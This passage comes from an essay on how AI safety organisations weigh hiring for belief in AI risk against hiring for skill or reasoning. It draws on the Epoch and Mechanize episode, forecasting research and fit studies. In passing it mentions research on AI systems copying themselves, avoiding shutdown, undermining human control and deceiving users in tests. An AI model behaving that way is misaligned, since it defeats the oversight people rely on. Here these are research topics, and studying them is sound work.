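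The reply's author conceded that it had a weakness, because Sevilla had posted those remarks on the day of the discussion, after the launch. The earliest clear statement from Sevilla that the author could find at the time was from January 2025, when he called slowing down AI development a mistake. By then Epoch had been taking safety funders' money for years. Sevilla said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical as he learned more. He also said his colleagues held a range of views.

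Mechanize has since started selling environments for training AI agents. Its job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, describes these as its core product and the leading AI labs as its customers. The company began with software engineering. Its agents practise in simulated offices with email inboxes, code editors and browsers, and receive rewards for completing tasks and penalties for failing, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Barnett has estimated that agents able to do any computer-based job are 10 to 20 years away, while the other two founders have estimated 20 to 30. It is not known how much the company has sped up AI, or whether a competitor would have done the same work without it.

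The episode partly supports belief screening. An interviewer who asked Barnett about AI risk would have got an honest and detailed answer, and could have turned him down. But Besiroglu was one of the founders, so only a funder could have screened him. And a question in 2022 would not have revealed what Sevilla came to think by 2025. With screening, Epoch would also have lost some of its work, which people who are very worried about AI used. Sevilla notes that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of rapid progress, rely heavily on it.

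The risk of empowering someone who later speeds up AI development is greatest with researchers, engineers and executives, whose knowledge is valuable to companies that build AI. An office manager who leaves a safety nonprofit can do little to speed up that work, whatever they believe.

Leong thought that someone "diligent, honest, wise and responsible" might be worth empowering even if their views were the opposite of the employer's, but that shared values matter when an employer cannot count on those qualities.

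Believing in AI risk does not guarantee restraint. Anthropic's founders worried about AI, yet they left OpenAI to start a competing company. Sevilla wrote that he would refuse to wait 100 years for AI even if the delay cut the risk of it being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knows would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it cut the risk a hundredfold. His figures were hypothetical, but a candidate who really put the risk at 15% would pass almost any test of belief in AI risk and could still want AI to arrive sooner.

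## The case for hiring on skill and leaving beliefs out

Asking candidates whether they fear AI protects an employer less than it seems to if someone can fear AI and still want it sooner. People who would hire on skill alone also think the question biases an organisation's research and makes outsiders trust it less, and that much safety work needs no particular view of AI.

### Findings that repeat the hiring criteria

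Yarrow Bouchard objected in the forum thread about Epoch AI that a forecasting group that hires only believers will restate the views it selected for. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of 100 qualified forecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2035 at 10%, and the other 40 put it at 60%. The average across all 100 is 30%, but a group that hires only from the 40 starts at 60% before doing any research. The research may move that figure, but readers can't tell how much of the published forecast came from the evidence and how much from the hiring.

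Bouchard had found it refreshing to hear one of Mechanize's founders say on Epoch's YouTube channel that such AI was 30 to 40 years away. A group that required belief in short timelines would not have employed that founder.

Leong replied that the proposal had never been to hire only people who expect powerful AI soon. David Mathers pointed out that someone can expect it late and still think it very dangerous. An employer could therefore select for concern about the danger and still have a range of views on timing. This works for a group that forecasts dates, as long as the two opinions aren't too closely correlated, but not for a group that estimates the danger itself, because it would be selecting researchers by their opinion on the question they are hired to study.

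Sceptics have biases too. Another participant worried that people who are optimistic about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, which could distort even an honest person's judgement.

Forecasts rely heavily on judgement, so they naturally reflect the forecaster's opinions. It is harder to establish whether opinions also affect the analysis of data. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The researchers had first said whether they wanted immigration laws tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

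The average estimates of teams for and against immigration differed only slightly. But after adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience, Borjas and Breznau found a gap that matched the teams' politics and was as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates. Five choices about how to set up the analysis accounted for about two-thirds of the difference, so most of the gap could arise without anyone faking results.

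However, this result may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers and traced the association to a coding error, which had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. Another critique, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, argues that the experiment showed no detectable bias. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, which Breznau co-wrote, had also concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. So the argument is strong for forecasts but much weaker for measurements, such as how often a model deceives its users in a test.

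Colleagues who all believe in AI risk may argue fiercely about what to do but never check that shared belief, which is the one a sceptic would attack. This weakens the common reply that believers' disagreements should keep them honest. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, accuses the movement of being too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, but people on both sides of that dispute can take the danger for granted.

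### Why outsiders discount a believer's alarm

An organisation's findings are of little use if the people who need them don't trust them. In March 2024, staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) feared that hiring the safety researcher Paul Christiano would compromise the objectivity of its new AI Safety Institute because of his ties to effective altruism, according to anonymous sources in VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*. The government appointed him head of AI safety anyway, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

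By September 2026 the distrust had reached the Trump administration, where leading voices attacked effective altruism that month, Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Some of the attacks may have had little to do with research quality. Forlini (2026) cites critics in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* who call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

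Evaluators, outside groups that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, have the most to lose from screening hires for their beliefs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have singled out people at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would police. One of the lead outside investigators of a security incident involving OpenAI is married to Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

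People can reasonably discount an alarm from someone who expected trouble. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous (again, the figures are invented). An evaluator whose staff have mixed expectations flags 16 of the dangerous models and 16 of the 80 safe ones, so half the models it flags are dangerous. An evaluator whose staff all expect trouble flags 18 of the dangerous models and 36 of the safe ones. It misses fewer dangerous models, but only a third of the models it flags are dangerous.

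The discount also has an upside for worried staff. Of the models they clear, 2 of 46 (about 4%) are dangerous, compared with 4 of 68 (about 6%) for the mixed staff. People who doubt AI risk should therefore find an all-clear from worried staff slightly more reassuring than one from mixed staff.

Evaluators would probably still face most of the distrust if they stopped asking job candidates about their beliefs. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that calls for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and objects mainly to their shared funders and the names that recur on their boards. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI and worked for Longview Philanthropy, a funder. The same objection would apply to someone with Hedley's career who was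 sceptical of AI risk.

Hiring habits also keep these networks closed. *AI safety is maturing*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on seven interviews and one written response from senior staff at AI safety organisations. Personal connections were the most common way into the operations and management jobs they described. An employer that stopped asking about beliefs could still hire through personal connections.

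Publishing the evidence might improve credibility more than changing the staff, since outsiders could then check it themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement. But Cotra also says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Until there are, outsiders have to rely partly on the judgement of the people doing the tests, and will want to know who those people are.

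### When "fit" means likeness

Employers who screen for values may not be measuring them. In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) studied how elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies hired professional staff. She interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, and asked some of them to assess invented résumés aloud. She also spent nine months as an unpaid intern in one firm's recruiting department, where she could not sit in on interviews but heard the interviewers argue afterwards about whom to hire.

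When Rivera asked interviewers to rank their criteria, 30 of the 40 in law put fit first, as did 26 of the 40 in banking and 16 of the 40 in consulting. Fit usually meant hobbies, background and manner, and seldom how a person worked. About four in five interviewers asked themselves, in some form, whether they would want to be stuck in an airport with the candidate.

One fictional applicant had adequate grades and relevant experience, and liked lacrosse and squash. A hiring manager at a law firm that thought of itself as rough and tumble turned him down because of the sports, while a manager at a more genteel bank chose him for the same reason. At the firm Rivera observed, a man who had done well on a business problem missed the second round because a manager found him too intellectual. One banker admitted skipping the numerical questions when he was getting on well with a candidate, because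 he didn't want to see the candidate flounder.

Consultants probably relied less on fit because their interviews included a 20-to-30-minute business problem, which gave them something else to judge. One might have expected them to care more about fit, since their work involves more contact with clients and colleagues than junior lawyers' work does. But Rivera compared only three industries, and they differ in many ways.

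Rivera's findings may not fully apply to AI safety. The jobs were entry-level, interviewers described them as "not rocket science", and most of the applicants had already passed a screen for elite universities. Rivera did not study whether the firms performed worse as a result, and she cites research suggesting that a match in work values can improve performance and retention.

Values questions can favour candidates who share the interviewers' vocabulary, even when they are about ethics and the mission. No one has reported safety organisations asking about hobbies such as squash, but five people on the hiring side of the field have described values questions that depend on familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate has attended and whether they know the jargon. *AI safety is maturing* warns that managers may confuse a lack of context with a lack of commitment. A hospital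 administrator who is deeply worried about AI could fail such an interview because she has never heard the term "x-risk".

Defenders of values interviews can answer that this is a reason to ask better questions. Rivera's evidence on consultants partly supports them, since using a set task reduced the weight consultants gave to fit but did not eliminate it. Their answer does not justify relying on a feeling that someone belongs.

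### Jobs an employer can check

Many jobs at a safety organisation produce results that a manager can inspect. An employer can hire testers to try to break into the systems a security engineer protects, and can see whether an infrastructure engineer's computing jobs finish or crash. Neither result depends on the engineer's beliefs about extinction risk, although a security engineer also has to be trustworthy with secrets, which a skills test will not show.

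Evaluation engineering only partly supports hiring on skill alone. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations omit critical components, such as how much a model's answers vary with the prompt. A competent sceptic of AI risk could find and fix such omissions. Decisions about which dangers to look for, and when to stop looking, are much harder to check, and someone who thinks a danger is imaginary might stop early.

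Employers already hire largely on skill for operations roles. The participants in *AI safety is maturing* disagreed about whether commitment or competence should come first, but nearly all of them relied on work tests for these roles. Most came from groups that work on governance or on building up the field, so their answers are weak evidence of how technical teams hire. People who run training programmes for the field think that, within operations, an experienced accountant or lawyer usually needs no background in AI safety but a programme manager does, because the job involves spotting opportunities that an outsider would miss.

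Some of the participants who put competence first also argued that applicants select themselves. In their view, anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects has already shown some commitment, so a further screen mostly loses good people. If they are right that few applicants lack commitment, base rates support their argument, because an imperfect interview can easily reject mostly committed people.

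This argument suits a small nonprofit better than Anthropic, where the pay gives even applicants indifferent to the mission a strong reason to apply. It also weakens the argument about biased research, because if sceptics don't apply, dropping the belief question won't bring them in. An employer that wants them will have to seek them out.

### Promoting a specialist

Staff do not always stay in the job they were hired for. In the discussion under *AI safety is maturing*, a commenter who used to run AI Safety ANZ, a small field-building group, said employers have two options. They can hire someone on skill alone and severely limit how far that person can rise, which is awkward, or they can insist from the start on reasonable alignment and an ability to understand strategy. The commenter thought hiring on skill alone might work for an accountant who is happy to remain an accountant, though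 another organisation might later hire that person for a role that doesn't suit them.

This is a real drawback, particularly in a group of ten people, where today's office manager may be running a programme next year. The commenter admitted to having little management experience, but the problem doesn't depend on the commenter's experience. An ambitious specialist who learns they can't move into any senior job will probably leave.

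An employer could instead wait and assess an employee's understanding of the strategy when they come up for promotion. By then it has seen them make decisions for a year or two, which is better evidence than an hour-long interview. A belief requirement for only the few senior jobs would also exclude fewer people than one for every job. But the organisation may find it has nobody ready to promote.

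People disagree about how quickly newcomers can learn the strategy. Several participants said that a competent senior professional can pick up enough context for most operations and management roles in weeks. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and reported that this person learned enough in weeks and greatly improved its efficiency. One commenter doubted that this was typical without a lot of individual mentoring. The commenter warned that people who reduce other worldviews to a few bullet points only think they understand them, and said they had made that mistake themselves.

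### Sceptics who change their minds

The most hopeful argument for hiring sceptics is that the work will persuade them to take AI risk seriously. Someone who spends a year testing models sees evidence that few outsiders see, and might come to worry for better reasons than a recruit who was already convinced.

The senior hire who learned the field in weeks is not quite an example, because not knowing about AI safety is different from doubting it. The same is true of Joping Chai, the people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive AI. Chai came from outside the AI safety community after jobs in consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's public service, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event announcement. The announcement gives no indication of what Chai thought about AI risk before or after joining.

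Evidence can also push people the other way, as it did Jaime Sevilla at Epoch. A research group would accept this because it would want staff to follow the evidence in either direction, but an employer that needs lasting commitment would see it as a problem.

### What evidence to look for

How much skill or credibility an employer should give up to lower the risk of a damaging departure is a value judgement. Most of the other claims are factual, and evidence could settle them:

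| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Hiring believers biases findings | Groups with different views answer the same questions, and someone scores their forecasts against events |
| Outsiders trust a mixed staff more | Readers rate the same report after learning different things about who wrote it |
| Interviewers mistake likeness for commitment | Ratings of identical answers, with and without the community's vocabulary |
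| Specialists don't need the belief | Performance and retention of believers and sceptics in the same job |
| Specialists hired on skill get stuck | Promotion records, and reasons for leaving |
| The work persuades sceptics | Staff estimates of AI risk on the first day and two years later, including those of people who left |

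## The case for testing how candidates reason and behave

On a middle view, staff may reach any conclusion about AI risk, provided that they reason carefully and agree not to do a few things that would betray the mission. In the debate over Epoch AI, Leong endorsed a proposal with the slogan "Hire for epistemic virtue, not belief conformity." Its example of a good hire is a researcher who thinks powerful AI is far off and the danger overblown, but who accepts that a forecasting institute should be cautious about its affiliations when so much is at stake.

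### Rules a sceptic could accept

An employer can rely on rules of conduct instead of belief when it can specify in advance what employees should do. If a company's rule is to delay a launch after an ambiguous safety warning, the launch is delayed even if the employee in charge thinks the danger is imaginary. But an employer can't write rules for where a researcher should look for hidden flaws in a model or when to stop looking, so the proposal also depends on hiring people who reason well.

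Leong concedes that the rules would be hard to enforce. Contracts that restrict what people do after they leave are legally doubtful in many places, and "cash in on the AI boom" is too vague to settle borderline cases. The proposal relies mainly on reputation and social pressure. As Bouchard pointed out, the community already had a norm of sorts against founding AI startups, but it did not prevent the founding of Mechanize.

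Bouchard's worry that a strict norm would drive nonconformists away makes sense, because they would give up more by promising to follow it. A worried researcher would think it wrong to speed up AI anyway, but someone like Matthew Barnett would give up both money and what he sees as a chance to help people. The promise could therefore screen candidates for belief in AI risk even if the employer never asked about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 worried candidates and 50 sceptics are qualified for a job. If they only have to promise to keep the employer's secrets, 49 worried candidates and 47 sceptics might agree. If they have to promise never to work on speeding up AI, 45 and 10 might agree, and sceptics would make up 18% of the remaining candidates instead of half.

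This is a good reason to keep the rules narrow. A sceptic can agree that it is wrong to leak a colleague's unpublished findings or hide a worrying test result. But narrow rules also prevent less. A rule about secrets would have stopped the founders of Mechanize only if they had needed secrets to start the company. Leong later wished for a second forecasting organisation that people could trust with sensitive findings. Leong thought its people would need "a proper sense of responsibility" but not uniform views. That sense of responsibility is probably harder to test for than a belief.

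### Measuring open-mindedness

Psychologists have a questionnaire for actively open-minded thinking, one of the habits that the middle view values. It is the tendency to weigh evidence against a favoured belief, spend enough time on a problem and consider other people's opinions. In a common version, people rate seven statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Agreeing that "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs" raises the score, and agreeing that "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers it. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, a review of 25 years of such scales, recommends a newer 13-item version.

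The best test of whether these scores matter comes from forecasting. Starting in 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to predict world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, made over two years by 743 people on the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The same people tended to do well throughout, and more open-minded forecasters were more accurate.

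The effect is small, though. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared many possible signs of skill using four seasons of the project's data. In this selection from their results, a higher figure means a stronger link with accuracy:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a separate set of questions | 0.74 | 515 |
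| Revising forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | 515 |
| Revising forecasts often | 0.32 | 515 |
| Reasoning tests (fluid intelligence) | 0.27 | 409 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.10 | 409 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 379 |

Hiring the top 10% of applicants on the open-mindedness questionnaire would improve forecasting accuracy by about 0.18 standard deviations (0.10 × 1.755), compared with about 1.3 for hiring on past accuracy. Even the 0.18 is uncertain, because in a later tournament the correlation between open-mindedness and accuracy was 0.15 in a season with 326 volunteers and zero in a season with 547 paid online workers. Candidates for a research job may also be more alike in open-mindedness than the public is, which would lower the correlation. They can also easily see which answers look good.

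Earlier experiments by Mellers and two other psychologists suggest why open-mindedness helps. The psychologists showed 183 people a screen of mixed objects, such as balls of four colours, for four seconds at a time. Participants had to say which kind was most common and could look again as often as they liked. The more open-minded participants looked more often and were more accurate. When the psychologists fixed the number of looks for another 220 people, open-mindedness made no difference.

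In the last experiment, 200 people predicted the results of old American football games and could request facts about the teams first. Open-minded people requested more facts. They did better on games that the favourite won, but not on upsets, where the facts favoured the losing team.

If open-minded people do better mainly because they look for more information, an interviewer who gives every candidate the same evidence will miss most of their advantage. It would be better to let candidates decide how much to look up and to watch what they ask for.

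### Scoring forecasts

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. The forecaster gives a probability that an event will happen, and the rest goes to its not happening. Once the result is known, the outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the other as 0. The score is the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities and the results, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Here is how it works for three invented forecasts:

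| Forecast | Result | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% that a company releases a new model by June | It did | (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² | 0.02 |
| 70% that a safety bill passes this year | It did not | (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)² | 0.98 |
| 20% that a rival doubles its staff | It did not | (0 − 0.2)² + (1 − 0.8)² | 0.08 |

The average is 0.36. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.50. Someone who leaned the same way on each question but was always certain would have scored 0, 2 and 0. That averages 0.67, which is worse than answering 50% every time, because of the one wrong answer.

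Calibration is one part of accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that most of the forecasters were fairly well calibrated. The best ones stood out because they were better at telling which events would happen. An employer that tested only calibration could pass someone who knows how often bills pass but cannot tell which ones will.

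Three forecasts are far too few to separate skill from luck. It takes about 100 questions to do that reliably, and the Good Judgment Project needed nine months. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes a procedure that saves time by tailoring a set of reasoning tests to each person. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. It explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87.

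An employer cannot get all of that accuracy on the day of the interview. According to a newsletter article about an earlier version, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the forecasting questions took a month or more to resolve. The reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variance. That version was also better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones, which could suit an employer that mainly wants to avoid careless reasoners.

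Candidates would have to take such a test under supervision. AI models now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so the results of a take-home test might only show which model a candidate used.

None of these studies validated a measure for hiring. Mellers and colleagues imagine a forecaster who "applies for the job", but the job is forecasting in their tournament. A group that hires forecasters can reasonably treat the test as a sample of the work, but nobody has shown that good forecasters are better at looking for hidden flaws in AI models or managing an office.

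Employers can also teach some of these skills. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to training in probability, which included looking for comparable past cases and watching for wishful thinking. The training made their forecasts more accurate. If new staff can learn such habits quickly, employers have less reason to reject candidates who lack them.

### Stating the other side's case

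A forecasting score does not measure whether someone understands the people they disagree with. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this on Econlib (2011), which he called the ideological Turing test, after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human. A person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Caplan considered passing a sign of objectivity and wisdom.

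*The Ideological Turing Test*, a forum post, quotes the procedure Caplan proposed. Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not really a liberal. The economist Paul Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Random votes would pick the impostor one time in six, so an impostor would pass if readers picked them no more often than that.

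An employer could ask sceptical candidates to write the best case for taking AI risk seriously, and worried candidates to write the best case against. People who hold the view defended in an essay would then read it alongside essays by real supporters and guess which author was pretending. Since all candidates argue against their own view, none gains by agreeing with the employer.

The test is less fair to people from outside the field, who may not know its vocabulary or standard arguments. Giving everyone the same short set of readings beforehand would help. Caplan argued for the test but offered no data, and there is no published figure for how well it predicts job performance.

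### Whether good reasoners agree about AI risk

If careful reasoning led everyone to the same view of AI risk, a test of reasoning would also be a test of belief. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, ran a relevant experiment in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the experiment brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophes included human extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation.

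The 11 sceptics were two experts in relevant fields and nine superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were all experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

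| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The two groups hardly converged, and the arguments may not explain even the small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

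Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Caplan thought a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it. By that standard, the result counts against both positions.

Despite their different headline figures, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the concerned group expected this in about 2045. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The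 concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a typical pair's gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The study shows that people can understand the opposing case, spend weeks on it and still give estimates more than a hundred times apart. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how often good reasoners disagree.

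In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to make predictions about several threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their near-term predictions on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%.

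The group that supplied most of the sceptics in the 2023 experiment forecast this badly. However, the AI questions were only part of the tournament, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. More accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about human extinction than the others. Selecting people for their record on short-term questions would therefore not have favoured either side, at least among these participants.

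Since then, superforecasters have moved closer to the experts on how fast AI is advancing. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys both groups in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups expected AI to have a bigger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and that superforecasters had raised their estimates about twice as much as experts had. By May 2026, superforecasters expected AI to outperform strong professionals at non-physical work in 2047, slightly sooner than the experts, who expected it in 2050.

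Even these newer forecasts may be too cautious. The median expert and the median superforecaster both predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

People can agree about how fast AI will advance and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Nearly 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

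A risk estimate of 0.1% or 25% therefore doesn't show that a candidate reasons badly. An employer can learn more from how the candidate responded to AI's progress. A sceptic who in 2022 expected much slower progress should be able to explain what they changed their mind about and why they are still not worried.

### An interview that does not score the conclusion

The interview below is an untested illustration. Interviewers give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, with 1 for anything between the two descriptions. A candidate needs 6 of 8 points to pass. The probability a candidate gives in the first answer earns no points by itself.

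| Question or task | 0 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an AI catastrophe this century, and what would change your estimate? | Relies on what respected people think, or says nothing would change it | Names evidence that would raise the estimate and evidence that would lower it, and says roughly by how much |
| After reading these articles, write the best case for the view you reject. | Writes a version that supporters would disown | Supporters who don't know the author take the essay for one of their own |
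| What did you expect AI to be able to do by now, and where were you wrong? | Recalls no prediction, or claims to have foreseen everything | Describes a specific mistake and what they changed because of it |
| A model has given one suspicious answer in a safety test. Request any of these ten records, then advise whether to delay its release. | Decides without looking, or ignores a record that contradicts their first guess | Requests records that could prove the first guess wrong, and says how sure they are |

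Candidates must also agree to keep confidential findings secret, report worrying test results in full, and tell the employer before starting an AI company during their employment.

The security engineer who puts the risk at one in ten thousand would do well, with 7 points. She can name two results that would raise her estimate and one that would lower it (2 points). Her essay in favour of AI risk is accurate but a little stiff (1). She admits that she expected AI to be much worse at finding software flaws, and now checks her own systems differently (2). She asks for the records most likely to show that the suspicious answer was a fluke and those most likely to show that it was not (2). She accepts the rules because they do not stop her from founding a company after she leaves.

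Another invented candidate puts the risk at 60%. He says that everyone who understands AI agrees with him and that nothing would change his mind (0). In his essay, he calls all the sceptics greedy or ignorant (0). He remembers expecting a disaster by 2025 but says luck prevented it (1). He recommends delaying the release without opening any of the records (0). He scores 1 point and fails, although he would pass almost any screen for belief in AI risk.

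Research supports some of the scoring. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite two studies in which forecasters tended to be more accurate if they mentioned comparable past cases when explaining their predictions (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32) or weighed opposing considerations (0.20 and 0.28). But they were explaining forecasts about world events, not answering an interviewer who could reject them.

Graders' own beliefs could still bias the scores. A grader who worries about AI risk may find a sceptic's evidence weaker than a believer's, even when the two answers are equally careful. To check for this, the employer could have a sceptic and a believer grade every answer separately, then compare the scores each gives to sceptical and believing candidates. If the believer consistently marks sceptics lower than the sceptic does, the employer needs better grading descriptions or different graders.

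The interview also does not test motive. Someone who reasons well and keeps every promise could score 8 out of 8 without caring whether the research succeeds. For work that managers cannot check, the employer would still have to find out whether the candidate cares.

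## Whether fit with an organisation predicts performance and retention

An employer that selects people who care about its mission expects them to work better or stay longer than other staff. Psychologists have tested this for decades in ordinary workplaces under the name person–organisation fit, but they still disagree about what the term covers. Kristof-Brown, Schneider and Su (2024), in *Person-Organization Fit Theory and Research*, list six puzzles from their careers in the field, and the first is what fit is.

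Many studies use measured fit, which compares an employee's values with the organisation's. A researcher has the employee rank a list of values, gets a ranking for the organisation from other people, and calculates how closely the two agree. Suppose a safety nonprofit ranks caution first, openness second, pay third and speed fourth. A candidate who ranks them openness, caution, speed, pay scores 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 is the reverse. A candidate who ranks them pay, speed, openness, caution scores −0.8. Other studies use perceived fit, which is someone's direct answer when a researcher asks how well a person fits in.

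The main reviews, from 2005 and 2006, cover ordinary work values, so they are better evidence about mission alignment than about belief in AI risk.

### Small effects that vary between workplaces

The average validity of 0.15 for job performance comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Arthur and colleagues looked at three outcomes:

| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation with fit | Lower credibility value |
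|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 36 | 5,377 | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| Staying in the job | 8 | 2,476 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Work attitudes | 109 | 108,328 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Work attitudes are job satisfaction, commitment to the organisation and the intention to stay. The true correlation varies between workplaces, and should be above the lower credibility value in about 95% of them. That value is above zero for attitudes, so people who fit better have better attitudes almost everywhere. It is below zero for performance and retention, so an employer can't assume that fit will help with either. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, fit would be useless or harmful for performance in about one workplace in six, and for retention in about one in ten.

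The average itself is more certain. For performance, it is 0.12 before correcting for imperfect measurement, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.17.

Arthur and colleagues are wary of hiring on fit unless an employer has checked that it predicts performance or retention in its own workforce. An employer needs to follow about 350 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Anthropic could do this, but few safety organisations are large enough, and a nonprofit with ten staff is far too small.

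*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) pooled 172 studies of several kinds of fit. It found a correlation of only 0.07 between fit with the organisation and overall performance, compared with 0.20 for fit with the job.

Fit seems to predict contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, better than it predicts performance on assigned tasks. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found correlations of 0.27 and 0.13 respectively. This ought to matter to safety organisations, because the case for shared values relies on effort that managers can't check. But the correlation with contextual performance was 0.45 when the same person rated both, and only 0.06 when different people did. A manager who feels that someone belongs will probably also rate that person as helpful. This bias can't explain the whole link between fit and performance, since the correlation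 with overall performance was still 0.18 when the raters were different people.

Job satisfaction and commitment explain part of the link between fit and both performance and retention. People who fit tend to be more satisfied and committed, and such people tend to work slightly better and stay longer. When Arthur and colleagues held these attitudes constant, the correlation with fit fell from 0.15 to 0.06 for performance and from 0.24 to 0.12 for staying. They warn that an employer who hires on fit may be choosing people who will be content in the job over people who will do it well. The employer may also have cheaper ways to make staff content, such as better managers. However, the calculation can't prove that attitudes come first, since people may like their work more because they do it well.

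### Who stays

There is less evidence on retention, but it is more favourable. Arthur and colleagues found a figure of 0.24 across eight samples, and Kristof-Brown and colleagues found 0.14 across ten. The figures differed even before any corrections (0.21 and 0.13), so the gap comes mostly from which studies each team included.

Even the lower correlation, 0.14, could matter to an employer. Suppose 20% of new staff leave within two years. With a correlation of 0.14 between fit and staying, about 16% of the better-fitting half would leave, compared with 24% of the other half. With a correlation of 0.24, the shares would be about 12% and 28%.

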